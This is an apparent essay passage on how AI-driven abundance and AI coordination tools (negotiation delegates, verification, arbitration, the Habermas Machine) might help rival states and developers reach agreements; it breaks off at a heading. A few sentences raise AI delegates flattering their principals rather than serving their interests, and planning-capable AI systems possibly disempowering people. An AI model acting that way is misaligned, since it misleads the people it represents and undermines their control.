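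So a lot depends on what conflict destroys. In his 2018 talk, Drexler said that "greed brings risk" and that, once risk is included, trying to take everything has a negative value. A war that wrecked the factories and laboratories behind the growth would fit the 92 percent case. A quiet technological victory, after which the loser still shares in cheap energy and medicine, would be closer to the 73 percent case. Abundance makes less difference where war is already ruinous. If A also loses 99 percent of what it started with when a grab fails, it needs a 95 percent chance of success after thousandfold growth, compared with 89 percent without any growth.

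### When enough is enough

Drexler acknowledges in a footnote that the logarithm does not fully capture how people value outcomes. He gives the example of someone with $100,000 a year to spend. Most people in that position would care far more about getting $200,000 instead of $100,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million, although both are equal gains on a logarithmic scale. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on people's circumstances when they judge it, and that no single formula holds across such a wide range.

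Suppose that value levels off faster as holdings grow, so that a holding *x* times as large as today's is worth 1 − 1/*x*. Without growth, a 90 percent share is worth 0.44 more than an equal split, but after thousandfold growth it is worth only 0.0004 more. Almost any other harm from a conflict, such as lost lives or a small risk of nuclear war, would outweigh this gain.

Even so, growth doesn't change the odds at which A would gamble between 90 percent and 10 percent with nothing else at stake, which remain 90 percent. Growth makes the larger share less valuable to A, but it also makes losing less painful. The temptation to gamble disappears entirely only when a party reaches a point where it wants no more. If A wants only 50 units, then after the growth even a 10 percent share gives it twice that.

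Some parties might never reach that point. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes a talk by Joe Carlsmith about "Locusts", beings that want to use all resources to replicate as fast as possible. If failure left it with 10 percent, a party that values the last unit as much as the first would try for 90 percent at odds only slightly better than even. With a 56 percent chance of success, it would gamble even if failure left it with none of the growth. Few governments have such simple aims, but one such rival would be enough to spoil the arrangement.

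Drexler adds that decision-makers must face a single large choice rather than a series of small ones. The table shows why. A thousandfold expansion takes about 17 rounds of 50 percent growth. If each round looks like a separate contest, and A loses only that round's growth when a grab fails, A will attempt one whenever its chance of success is better than 41 percent. Governments that review their policy every year or two may never see the large choice that is supposed to discourage a grab.

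### Why a bid for dominance is a bad bet

Two equally matched rivals each have about a 50 percent chance of success. Under logarithmic utility, this is below the 92 percent that either would need to justify trying to take 90 percent of a thousandfold larger total. It is also below the 73 percent needed without growth if failure would leave the rival with only 10 percent. Rivals are tempted to try when they believe they are well ahead, but Drexler (2025) argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that nobody can justifiably believe this.

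Drexler gives several reasons. Experts disagree about what current AI systems can do, and new methods keep proving forecasts based on computing power wrong. Automated AI research makes surprises more likely. States also know little about each other. For example, Chinese hackers had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before the United States discovered the operation, known as Volt Typhoon, in 2023. Military technology also often performs unexpectedly in war, as tanks and machine guns did in the First World War.

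Drexler also thinks it would be dangerous for the uncertainty to end. A nuclear power that saw itself losing the race might regard defeat as a threat to its existence and strike first, so the leader is in most danger just as it becomes confident of winning. He mentions an attack using nuclear explosions high above the sea, whose electromagnetic pulse could destroy data centres hundreds of kilometres away without directly killing anyone. The attacker might gamble that the other side would retaliate only in kind.

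All this is a good reason not to count on victory, but less clearly a reason for restraint. A government that does not know how far its rival has progressed may race harder to be safe, and uncertainty also makes it easier to cheat secretly on an agreement. Drexler (2025), in *Coercive Cooperation*, concedes that when nobody can weigh the risks carefully, a state seeking deterrence behaves just like one seeking superiority. Leaders also sometimes feel more certain than they should, as the Tsar's advisers did in 1904.

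### Defence that a rival can check

The four possible outcomes in *Coercive Cooperation* look like this:

| | B cooperates | B seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 95, B gets 95 | A gets −100, B gets 100 |
| **A seeks dominance** | A gets 100, B gets −100 | each may get 100 or −100 |

Cooperation here means defensive security and material abundance for both rivals. The argument about shares implies that this is worth almost as much as victory. According to Drexler, informed and rational states that trusted each other would choose it. Actual states don't because they think it is technically impossible, and since no state willingly accepts defeat, the only option left is an arms race.

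With these payoffs, however, states could recognise the option and still not take it, because they face the prisoner's dilemma of the pause-or-race game. If each has an even chance of winning the arms race, its average payoff from that race is 0. A then does better by seeking dominance whatever B does, getting 100 instead of 95 if B cooperates and 0 instead of −100 if B does not.

Verification could change that. Suppose B sometimes notices A's bid in time to respond, and the two then fall back into the arms race. If B notices more than 5 percent of such bids, A expects less from trying than the 95 it would get from mutual cooperation, so it does better to cooperate as long as B does, and the game becomes a trust dilemma. If mutual cooperation were worth only 50, B would have to notice more than half of all bids. Abundance and verification therefore support each other in Drexler's scheme,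 because inspectors can be less reliable when a state has less to gain by cheating.

Drexler proposes that states use structured transparency for verification and build defensive weapons on an enormous scale for security. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that rivals are safest when defence has the advantage over attack and when each can tell the other's defensive weapons from offensive ones. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), Drexler adds that defence can prevail even if each defensive weapon is less efficient than an offensive one. If states agree to use their new factories for defence, and can check each other's compliance, defensive weapons can outnumber offensive ones by a huge margin.

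CWPS (2025), an advocacy blog, argues that cheap autonomous drones have started an era in which offence dominates. This does not refute Drexler, who describes a deliberate choice about what to build in much larger quantities. But the same factories could make attack drones, so the defence he describes works only after the agreement it is meant to make possible.

The order in which these capabilities arrive creates another difficulty. Drexler expects provably secure software first, then structured transparency, then enormous productive capacity. Verifiable defence on an overwhelming scale comes last because it depends on the other three. States could therefore be able to build new weapons very quickly before they have the defences. Fearon's commitment problem would be worst during that period, because a state that expected its rival to complete its defences first would have a reason to attack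 before it did.

### Pressing a rival towards its own interests

Drexler recommends a "late pivot" because he considers it unrealistic to ask states to stop racing now. Governments would keep competing while analysts prepared plans for defence and verification, so that leaders would have plans available when the risks became alarming enough, even if they had not asked for them. In 2018 he described this moment as a "hard shove" from reality. Unofficial talks between experts from rival countries, known as track-two diplomacy, could produce draft agreements in advance.

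The plan would also reduce some of the institutional inertia. Arms makers and intelligence agencies would have plenty to do in a defensive build-up, and much of what they had developed for the race would still be useful, so they would have less reason to block the change than if a treaty simply stopped their work.

If one side sees the opportunity before the other, Drexler recommends what he calls coercive cooperation: pressuring a rival to accept an arrangement that benefits both. He relies on Thomas Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings. A threat is a promise to punish, and the other side may not believe it because carrying out the punishment may also hurt the side that made it. A warning describes what will happen anyway. For example, "If you attack our homeland, we'll defend ourselves" is believable without special proof of resolve. In an arms race, one side can warn that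 continuing may destroy both, and expect some officials on the other side to agree.

This would probably work less cleanly in practice than on paper. A state that issues the warning while building its own weapons will look like it is making a threat. Drexler also says that if a rival understands that mutual security is feasible and still refuses it, the refusal signals possible hostile intent, and that more military preparation would then be a natural response. But a rival that merely doubts the technology would also refuse, and the two refusals look the same from outside, so a state could mistake doubt for hostility and speed up the race.

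Drexler's claim that the defensive option gets little attention is better supported. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article in a US military journal, presents artificial general intelligence as the ultimate asymmetric weapon, beyond even nuclear precedents. Officers who think of AI this way will plan to get it first.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* draws together 27 of Drexler's articles. In it, he claims that none of this requires a receptive political environment, only understanding that spreads through networks of analysts and advisers. He worked on the text with the AI system Claude. Commenters on the discussion forum LessWrong complained that it was vague and did not support its claims. Cotton-Barratt had recommended it as a starting point but toned down the recommendation after reading their comments.

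Cotton-Barratt calls Drexler's approach "strategic judo", meaning that Drexler wants to arrange things so that powerful actors push towards good outcomes for their own reasons. Cotton-Barratt likes the idea, but he says Drexler has little to say about some important questions, including which effects of AI will come first, how a world with such capabilities could go badly wrong, and what technical or policy work would be especially valuable now. He would like to see concrete steps and realistic scenarios. The scenario in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* doesn't meet that need. It moves from preparation to a tipping point, a transformation of military forces and a new balance, but at the crucial stage Drexler writes only that urgency overcomes institutional friction. He doesn't say which government moves first, or why the other government believes it.

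### Rank, power and fear

Two states cannot both be first, however much their economies grow. Drexler accepts that the desire for status limits his argument, though he thinks abundance makes this less of a problem. In his talk he pictured a world where billionaires keep their lead and build starships, while the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. That may well satisfy people who mainly want to live comfortably, but it would do less to satisfy a government that aims to be the leading power.

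Territory raises a similar problem. Drexler told an audience in 2018 that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd in a future of great abundance. This is plausible for fish and gas, but states also fight over land for reasons of history and pride. He later admitted that his payoffs, 95 for cooperation and 100 for victory, may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" and of recovering sacred national soil.

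Drexler considers the desire for power over others a harder problem than the desire for status, and links it to security. If A has 900 units and B has 100, B is 200 times as rich as before but may have a neighbour with nine times its military budget. He answers that other people's resources are a threat only if they use them against you, and that good defences could protect B despite the imbalance. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* he states this as a conclusion and says that the subject needs more investigation. Without such defences, B has a good reason to fight for the larger share even if it has no use for the wealth.

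*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) treats a security architecture that keeps competing powers stable as a prerequisite for enjoying the benefits of AI. That order seems right. The prospect of abundance may motivate rivals to build such an architecture, but future wealth cannot replace it.

An agreement could make both countries richer and still harm some of the people whose consent it needs. In a footnote, Drexler sets aside the people who lose during the transition. Deep disruption seems inevitable to him in any future with such technology, so he considers it moot whether that future would be better than the present. This is reasonable if the technology is coming anyway. But a worker who loses a job, or a ruling party that expects to lose office, compares the agreement with what they have now and may try to stop it.

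### Deals that only uncertainty makes possible

Drexler's argument relies on rivals being unsure who would win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) draws a more urgent conclusion from this uncertainty, that some deals are available only while it lasts. For example, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from an insurance policy before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards.

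Forethought imagines that the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and that, without a deal, one will gain a decisive advantage and end up with 10,000 units while the other has 1. With logarithmic utility and even odds, each side values this gamble no more than a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer 5,000 each. Any split that gives each more than 100 would benefit both, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 units to bargain over.

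The surplus shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer.

| Chance that the United States wins | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

An even split suits both sides as long as each side's chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 percent. If the United States had a 99 percent chance, it would want at least 91 percent of everything. A deal would still be possible in theory, but China would have to accept whatever share it was offered.

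Waiting for more information therefore shrinks the surplus on average. Suppose the odds are even today, and next year's news is equally likely to raise the American chance to 90 percent or lower it to 10 percent. Either way, the surplus falls from 9,800 to 6,016. A side that is already ahead may still prefer to wait if the split is fixed, but the other side can make both better off by offering it a larger share to settle now.

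Drexler wants states to turn to cooperation once the danger is obvious, but by then it may also be obvious who is likely to win, and the likely winner would have less reason to cooperate. His plan avoids this problem only if the winner stays uncertain until very late, which he expects but cannot guarantee.

Forethought's result also assumes that the two sides agree on the odds. If each believes it has a 95 percent chance of winning, each will demand about 6,310 of the 10,000 units, and no deal is possible. Fearon's obstacle of private information then applies again, and AI tools that gave both sides a shared and honest estimate would help. They would have to be used with some care, because an estimate that clearly favoured one side would shrink the surplus.

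Keeping the deal is harder than making it, because the commitment problem returns once one side is sure it could take nearly everything. Forethought considers several remedies. The two sides could grow at the same pace, so that neither gets far enough ahead to win by cheating. They could renew the deal in stages, build AI systems that enforce it even against their own governments, or jointly create an armed enforcer. Forethought is unsure whether any of these remedies would work but is more hopeful than not.

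Growing in step may also conflict with Drexler's plan for defence. Forethought notes that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty deliberately limited defences, because each superpower was less tempted to cheat while it remained vulnerable to the other. Drexler wants to end that vulnerability. The two plans may be compatible if both sides' defences improve together, but if one side finished its defences first, there would be a strong reason to break the deal.

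### The danger of deciding too early

People who sign early may not understand what they are giving away. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought cites this as a warning about trading claims to future resources. A government could make a similar mistake for a whole country, and the people bound by it might have no way to earn back what it signed away.

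Forethought suggests letting people commit only part of their eventual claim on the future, perhaps 10 percent, and letting a later, trusted AI system cancel deals that were clearly unwise when made. Short terms would also help. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But near the end of a fixed term, both sides have a reason to race for a stronger position in the next negotiation.

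Replying to the forum version, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), posted by finm, Cotton-Barratt wondered whether the parties could extend the idea of an escape clause to the whole deal. They would agree only on general principles of exchange and leave wiser people in the future to interpret them fairly. This reduces the risk of locking in a mistake, but gives a cautious government less to rely on, since it cannot know what its successors will consider fair.

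Another reader, OscarD, worried that dividing the future between two powers would preserve the conditions for war and threats between them. He preferred that the United States and China jointly build one superintelligence that gave weight to the values of both. Michael Dickens replied that if the two countries were willing to cooperate that closely, he would much prefer them to agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad consensus on how to make it safe.

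## What do recent proposals for AI coordination tools ask people to build?

Cotton-Barratt wanted Drexler to say what technical work would be especially valuable now. A March 2025 memo by Cotton-Barratt and Lizka Vaintrob for Forethought, a research organisation, is almost entirely about that question. They want people to build certain AI tools sooner than companies otherwise would, to reduce existential risks (dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects).

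To deal with a danger, people have to see it coming, agree on a response and carry it out. Forethought wants AI tools for each step. AI forecasters and fact checkers would help people see a danger coming. Automated safety research, better information security and systems that spot new pathogens would help them act.

Some of these tools would also make agreements easier. A forecaster that both sides trusted could give overconfident rivals a shared estimate of the odds. Better security would make powerful models harder to steal, so a developer that agreed to pause would have less reason to fear that a thief would continue its work.

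Forethought proposes negotiation tools for talks with too many parties, too little time or too much confidential information. These tools could search a large range of possible deals and estimate how each possible coalition would view them. It also proposes verification tools for agreements that everyone would sign if they trusted the others to comply. An AI arms inspector could examine a laboratory without revealing its secrets, and Forethought suggests that a sufficiently robust system could enforce some of a treaty's terms. Structured transparency would let governments check that nobody is building extremely destructive weapons, with less intrusion than ordinary surveillance.

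### Why hurry tools that may come anyway?

Forethought argues for starting now on the grounds of differential acceleration, which means speeding up chosen protective uses of AI so that they arrive before the dangers they address. It largely accepts that somebody will eventually sell any valuable tool, and doubts that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades. But markets take time and leave gaps, so tools that few customers would pay for, or that few people have imagined, could arrive many months or even years sooner. Work on the most profitable or fashionable tools may gain only weeks or a few months.

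*Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates the delay with Covid vaccines. Scientists had proved the underlying mRNA technology by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic.

Finishing a tool a few months sooner can matter a lot if it means the tool arrives before the danger it addresses. Suppose a verification tool will be ready in 24 months, and the AI system that a treaty is meant to prevent could arrive at any time between 12 and 36 months from now, with every month equally likely. The tool has a 50 percent chance of coming first. If its builders finish three months early, that chance rises to 62.5 percent.

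Once the tool is finished, the parties still have to test it and negotiate a treaty. If that takes another nine months, they are ready in time in only 12.5 percent of cases, or 25 percent if engineers finish the tool three months sooner. Cutting three months from the talks would have the same effect.

Forethought also considers it easier to speed up useful technology than to slow down dangerous technology. If a campaigner persuades one company to drop a dangerous product, another company may take its place, but someone who wants a treaty-checking tool can start building it. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that builders can attract a broad coalition because nearly everyone welcomes useful applications, whereas trying to delay a technology creates opponents.

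An AI fact checker helps its first user even if nobody else wants it. An AI mediator or inspector helps only if both sides accept it, so two rival governments would have to agree to use one before it could help them reach other agreements.

### How to speed up a tool

Forethought suggests collecting specialised data and writing tests, such as a benchmark for automated negotiators, because developers can train a model well for a task only if they have good examples of it and some way of grading the results. It mentions AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Negotiation is harder to grade than Go, where the rules determine who won, because nobody can look up what two governments really wanted and check whether they got as much of it as they could. Invented negotiations with known payoffs avoid this problem but are less like real ones.

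Developers can also add scaffolding, which is software around a finished model that helps it with a particular task. The next model may make the scaffolding obsolete, but building it is still worthwhile if it helps at a critical time.

As AI systems take over research, progress on a tool will depend increasingly on how much computing power somebody assigns to it. Forethought wants supporters to persuade company leaders and governments before that happens. Other obstacles have little to do with AI. A working negotiation tool may still need a better interface, a trusted brand or stronger privacy protection before anyone adopts it.

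In a 2025 memo on AI applications, including automated safety research as well as coordination tools, Forethought estimated that perhaps 30 percent of people in the existential-risk field should already be focusing on these applications, and thought the share could reasonably exceed half later. It argued that few people were working on them and that many could do so in parallel, whereas people in politics compete for a few important opportunities for influence.

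80,000 Hours drew heavily on the memo but recommended the work to fewer people. It would like perhaps a few hundred more people, preferably thoughtful and entrepreneurial ones, to work on improving AI tools for understanding and coordination. It says that nobody yet knows which projects will be most useful, that some will probably achieve very little, and that others could do harm.

### Would this bring dangerous AI closer?

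Some people who want AI to develop more slowly worry that any work on applications speeds up the whole field. Forethought replies that this depends on the application. It considers negotiation tools peripheral to core AI progress. These tools might add a little to the excitement and investment in AI, but they would also draw talented people away from other AI work, and Forethought expects the net effect on the speed of progress to be very small. Methods that automate safety research, however, may also help automate research on more powerful AI. For those, Forethought would weigh the harm of faster progress against the benefit of having the tool early.

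80,000 Hours worries more about the skills involved, because good forecasting could make AI systems better planners, and systems that plan very well might be able to disempower people. It therefore considers fact checkers much safer to build than tools that rely on strategic planning or persuasion. By that standard, negotiation looks less peripheral than Forethought suggests, since a good negotiator must both plan and persuade. Adding a negotiating interface to an existing model does little to improve these skills, but training a model specifically to win negotiations could improve them a good deal.

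Forethought also considers the opposite worry, that the work will make no lasting difference. Once a charity starts building a tool, companies that would otherwise have built it may leave it alone, so the charity only replaces their work. Later AI systems may also reproduce years of work with little effort. Deep learning, for instance, made earlier translation software obsolete.

Its answer is that builders can pick tools with weak commercial demand, or work that AI will be slow to take over, such as work that needs human participants. They can also collect data that will still be useful for later models. Even a brief lead may be enough if it comes at the right moment, though builders would need some idea of when that will be.

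### Eight sketches

The 2025 memo gives little detail about what a coordination tool would look like. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) introduces a series that describes such tools, along with others for public debate, personal decisions and strategic awareness. Forethought calls the coordination tools it wants "defence-favoured", because it fears that carelessly designed versions would help cartels and coup plotters as much as anyone else.

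The table lists six of them, roughly in order of how achievable Forethought considers them with present technology.

| Tool | What it would do | Forethought's view of feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | Interview between 3 and 300 people separately, summarise where they agree and disagree, and revise a proposal until it has broad support | Fairly feasible now |
| Automated negotiation | Let AI delegates bargain through a neutral AI mediator and bring proposals back to their principals | People can experiment now, but the security needed for high-stakes talks does not exist |
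| Easy arbitration | Settle disputes over agreements quickly and cheaply | Basic versions of most steps work, but judgement, conflicting evidence and provable neutrality remain hard |
| Background networking | Search continuously for people who could trade or cooperate with each other | Within technical reach, but with a serious conflict between privacy and the danger of secret collusion |
| Structured transparency for democratic oversight | Compare an institution's public claims with its internal records | Decent reliability is possible today, but an institution that falsifies its records is much harder to check |
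| Confidential monitoring and verification | Examine one party's private data, answer agreed questions for the other party, then delete the data | Technically difficult, because the most useful versions need very high reliability |

A club could use fast facilitation this year, but a treaty in which two states limit each other's AI training runs would need secure negotiation and confidential monitoring. Forethought considers neither ready for stakes that high.

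An AI arbitration system would first read the contract and ask both parties to confirm its interpretation. If a dispute arose, it would collect documents and records, interview each side, and consider the case from several viewpoints, including legal precedent and common-sense morality. It would explain its decision and could release money that the parties had deposited in advance. A dissatisfied party could pay a small fee for a more thorough automated review or a larger one for human auditors, and could ultimately go to court.

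Such a system might take only days to settle a dispute between two AI developers that had agreed to a pause but disagreed about whether a training run was a permitted experiment. The prospect of a quick ruling might also make them more willing to sign the agreement. Forethought warns, however, that the ruling matters only if courts recognise it or the contract enforces itself. Two companies in one country may be able to meet that condition, but two rival states probably could not.

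Democratic oversight tools, by contrast, are for institutions that are accountable to the public but may not want to disclose what they have done. Forethought's example is the British Post Office, whose faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. An AI system with access to internal records might have detected that they contradicted the Post Office's public statements. Developers could first test the method on past cases whose documents are now public, such as that of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails were released.

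Two supporting technologies would make the six tools more useful. One is AI delegates that learn what their principals want from interviews or, with permission, from emails and other records. Most of the tools work better with such delegates. Forethought considers present systems reliable enough for many everyday purposes, but nobody has worked out how to make a delegate serve its principal's deeper interests when flattery would please the principal more.

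Forethought proposes "charter tech", which would analyse rules before people adopt them. Given a draft treaty or company charter, it would predict how people might exploit the terms and suggest safer ones. The builders could test its predictions on online communities that change their rules often. Forethought does not assess the tool's feasibility separately. It warns that a tool for finding loopholes would also help people who want to exploit them, and therefore favours making it widely available.

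Companies already have commercial reasons to build facilitation, negotiation, arbitration and networking tools. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter on AI agents in digital markets, describes agents that search, negotiate and buy for consumers at much lower transaction costs. Forethought expects diplomats to adopt such tools later than businesses. Confidential monitoring may need large investments before it earns revenue, and many of its benefits would go to people who had not paid for it. Forethought's argument for acceleration is therefore strongest for the tools that states would need most.

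### Bargaining among millions of people

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Séb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, proposes giving everyone a personal AI agent to bargain for them. The parties to a slowdown in AI might be four companies or two governments, but Krier is interested in disputes that affect too many people for them all to negotiate, which he blames on the transaction costs that Coase described. For example, nobody can ask everyone on a street what they would accept in return for putting up with a lorry's exhaust fumes, so a council bans lorries or lets them all through.

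Suppose driving down a street saves a delivery company $3. Each of the 20 households there would accept 10 cents for the fumes, so the lorry's agent pays $2 and drives through. If one family has a child with asthma and wants $2 instead, the total rises to $3.90 and the lorry takes another route. In an emergency the price could fall to zero. Krier would use this kind of bargaining for commercial matters, and give everybody an equal vote on questions such as the character of a neighbourhood.

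People can also hold out for an absurd price. When a developer wants to build among existing homes, Krier suggests that the homeowners form a club. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and the software makes the developer a single offer at a common price. Krier thinks honesty would then be each owner's best strategy, because exaggerating could prevent the deal without raising anyone's payment.

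That is not quite right if every owner has to consent. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the developer would pay up to $150,000 in total but keeps that limit secret. The common price has to be at least $30,000, or the third owner would refuse. If that owner claims to need $45,000, the total is $135,000, the developer still accepts, and each owner gets $15,000 more. The owner who sets the price can gain by exaggerating, but risks asking for too much.

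Krier also proposes a tax on the value that people claim. At a rate of 1 percent, someone who blocks a building by claiming that their house is worth $10 million would pay $100,000 a year. This discourages exaggeration better than the club does, but it needs an authority that can collect the tax.

Krier accepts that his scheme needs a state to enforce contracts, and a political decision about who starts with which rights. As with Coase's doctor and confectioner, those rights determine who pays whom. He also sets limits on what people may bargain over. Nobody can put a price on releasing a deadly pathogen, so he leaves preventing catastrophes to the state, although he thinks the same technology could help with that.

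Krier's scheme has the same difficulty between states as the commitment tools. He cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to abuse it later, because nobody can enforce a contract against the sovereign. Krier hopes public records and automated audits would give people in power more to lose by abusing it. He mentions disputes between states only as something agents might "perhaps one day" help with.

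Krier's agents would therefore do little to bind two governments, but they might represent people left out of an agreement between a few powerful parties. For example, if a joint slowdown by AI companies gave subscribers less for their money, agents acting for millions of them could estimate the loss and negotiate compensation. But Krier acknowledges that the agents could not bargain over the catastrophe the slowdown was meant to prevent.

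A reader of Krier's essay objected that some transaction costs are useful. When applying for a job took effort, an application showed real interest. Now that AI can write a tailored application in seconds, employers receive many more and learn less from each. The same could happen in diplomacy if a government can produce a hundred detailed peace proposals overnight, because a detailed proposal would no longer show that the government is serious.

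### Who is paying for the tools

The largest recent programme is *Scaling Trust*, from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It funds open-source tools and basic research to help AI agents coordinate securely, as well as competitions to test them. Its budget is £49.8 million, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026). Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £100,000 to £3 million per team for tools and basic research, with the next deadline on 31 October 2026.

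The programme's reasoning is close to Krier's, and Krier thanks the programme's director, Alex Obadia, for comments on his essay. Obadia (2026) writes that AI is "collapsing" the transaction costs Coase described. He pictures many agents, each with its own objectives and its owner's private information, rather than one all-powerful system.

The competitions will be held in ARIA's Arena, a physical space due to open in early 2027. AI agents there will run small organisations that trade, operate machines and sell real products, while rival teams earn rewards for finding weaknesses. This should be a much harder test than a demonstration without opponents, but it will still be a test of buying and selling. An agent that honours a commercial contract while rivals attack it may not be able to tell whether a government is hiding a data centre.

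Other funding is smaller. In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks of work, so that researchers and builders could start pilot projects on coordination and understanding. Some fellows built prototypes. The coordination sketches include no prototypes, partly because their writers doubted that they were the best people to build them.

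The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* invites research on the safety of large groups of interacting agents and names ARIA's programme thesis as one of its inspirations. *Request for proposals AI for forecasting and sound reasoning* announced grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects that would help people predict events and reason better. Those grants could produce the trusted forecasters that Forethought wants, but they do not cover tools for negotiation or inspection.

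Most of this money therefore supports research or early experiments, and none of the programmes is mainly about agreements between states. Forethought says the market neglects treaty verification, and the recent funders have not yet done much to support it.

### Are the gains there to find?

These proposals all assume that some agreements would benefit everyone involved. People miss these agreements because they cannot consider enough options, have secrets to protect, or get the right tools too late.

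At least some negotiators are short of time and attention. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that mediation teams in armed conflicts are often small, pressed for time and short of secure analytical support. It predicts that AI will help them combine information, translate, explore scenarios and monitor agreements, provided it does not undermine their neutrality or confidentiality.

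It is less clear that AI developers have the same problem. The heads of the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace at almost the same time, without any special tool. They may need more help turning this general wish into exact limits, audits and exceptions. They also have secrets that affect the terms of an agreement, as Anthropic's disclosure about its unreleased models showed, so confidential tools could help them even if they have plenty of time to talk.

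Whether an agreement would benefit everyone can also depend on which terms the parties are willing to discuss. A developer that would lose from a pause alone might accept one in return for money, access to chips or a share of later profits, so a negotiating tool that covers only the pause could miss such deals.

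## Can AI find agreements that human negotiators miss?

Suppose states A and B are negotiating a treaty with two open issues: how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, and how much access inspectors get to data centres. A wants a low limit and narrow access, and B wants a high limit and wide access. If each state divided 100 points between the issues according to their importance to it, A would give 80 to the compute limit and 20 to access, and B would do the reverse.

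| Outcome | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| They split the difference on both issues | 50 | 50 |
| A sets the compute limit and B sets the access | 80 | 80 |
| B sets the access and they split the difference on the limit | 40 | 90 |
| B sets the compute limit and A sets the access | 20 | 20 |

The second row is an example of trading across issues, which negotiators also call logrolling. Each side gives way on what it values less. Splitting the difference gives each side 30 fewer points than the trade, though it looks fair. Negotiators who settle one issue at a time can easily split the difference on each because they never consider the issues together.

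### How hard is the search?

In a negotiation over two issues, anyone who knows how many points each side gives each option can find the trade. A treaty with 20 issues and 5 options for each has 5²⁰ possible packages, or about 95 trillion. A computer that checked a million packages every second would need about three years to check them all.

The search is often easier than this suggests. If the value of one issue doesn't depend on how the parties settle the others, each side can score the 100 options separately, and a spreadsheet could then show which side cares more about each issue. The search becomes hard when issues interact. For example, a state might accept a strict compute limit only if inspectors have enough access to catch cheats. Software then has to compare whole packages, although good search methods can skip most of them. The AI developers' proposals of November 2026 are a comparatively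 small problem, with perhaps 1,024 packages.

Getting the points is harder, because each side has reasons to hide its points from the other and may not know them well itself.

### What an AI delegate would do

In the process Forethought sketched, an AI delegate starts by reading background documents and interviewing its principal. It can't ask the principal to score every package, so it infers their preferences from a limited number of questions about trade-offs. For example, it might ask whether the principal would accept a compute limit 10 percent higher in return for two fewer inspections a year. If something important comes up later and the delegate can't predict the principal's view, it asks.

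The delegate also estimates what the other side wants and chooses a strategy. An AI mediator hears from both delegates in confidence and searches for packages that both principals would like. Each delegate then brings its principal a proposal and explains the trade-offs and how hard it would be to get more. This process assumes that the delegates are loyal and that the principals answer honestly, although exaggerating can sometimes benefit them.

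The delegate doesn't need to know A's exact points. If it thinks A would put 60 on the compute limit and 40 on access, it will still look for the right trade. But if it thinks A cares more about access, it will push for access and be willing to give up the compute limit. If both delegates get their side's priorities backwards like this, they will agree on the last row of the table, which gives each side 20, and both will report success.

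Even with a better model, the results of delegated bargaining depend on the principal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites Imas et al. (2025), which found that results still varied substantially from one principal to another.

### Common ground among citizens

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the Habermas Machine, the best-known experiment with an AI mediator. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

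People in small groups, usually of five, each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements. Another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system selected the statements that did best in this simulated election. The members then ranked the selected statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to revise it.

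The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one person in each to mediate. The mediators were trained and received a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. The machine wrote somewhat longer statements, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. A separate set of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the group's opinions.

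Using the criticisms to revise the statement also helped. In three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised version to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. Groups were less divided after using the machine, but not after exchanging opinions directly.

This is a modest lead over amateurs. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later discussion of the experiment, puts more weight on speed and scale, because the machine took seconds while human mediators took several minutes. It also reports that the machine gave minority views too much weight after processing the criticisms. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships in a deliberation. Diplomats may have a practical reason to agree, since they have to defend a compromise at home and may find that easier if they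 worked it out themselves.

More important for treaties, nobody in these groups had to give anything up. Someone can endorse a statement about taxes without paying any more tax. The machine also handled one question at a time and couldn't detect that one person cared far more about taxes and another about the voting age. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can find wording that people with different views will accept, which is part of drafting a treaty, but it doesn't test trading across issues.

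### Do AI delegates find the trades?

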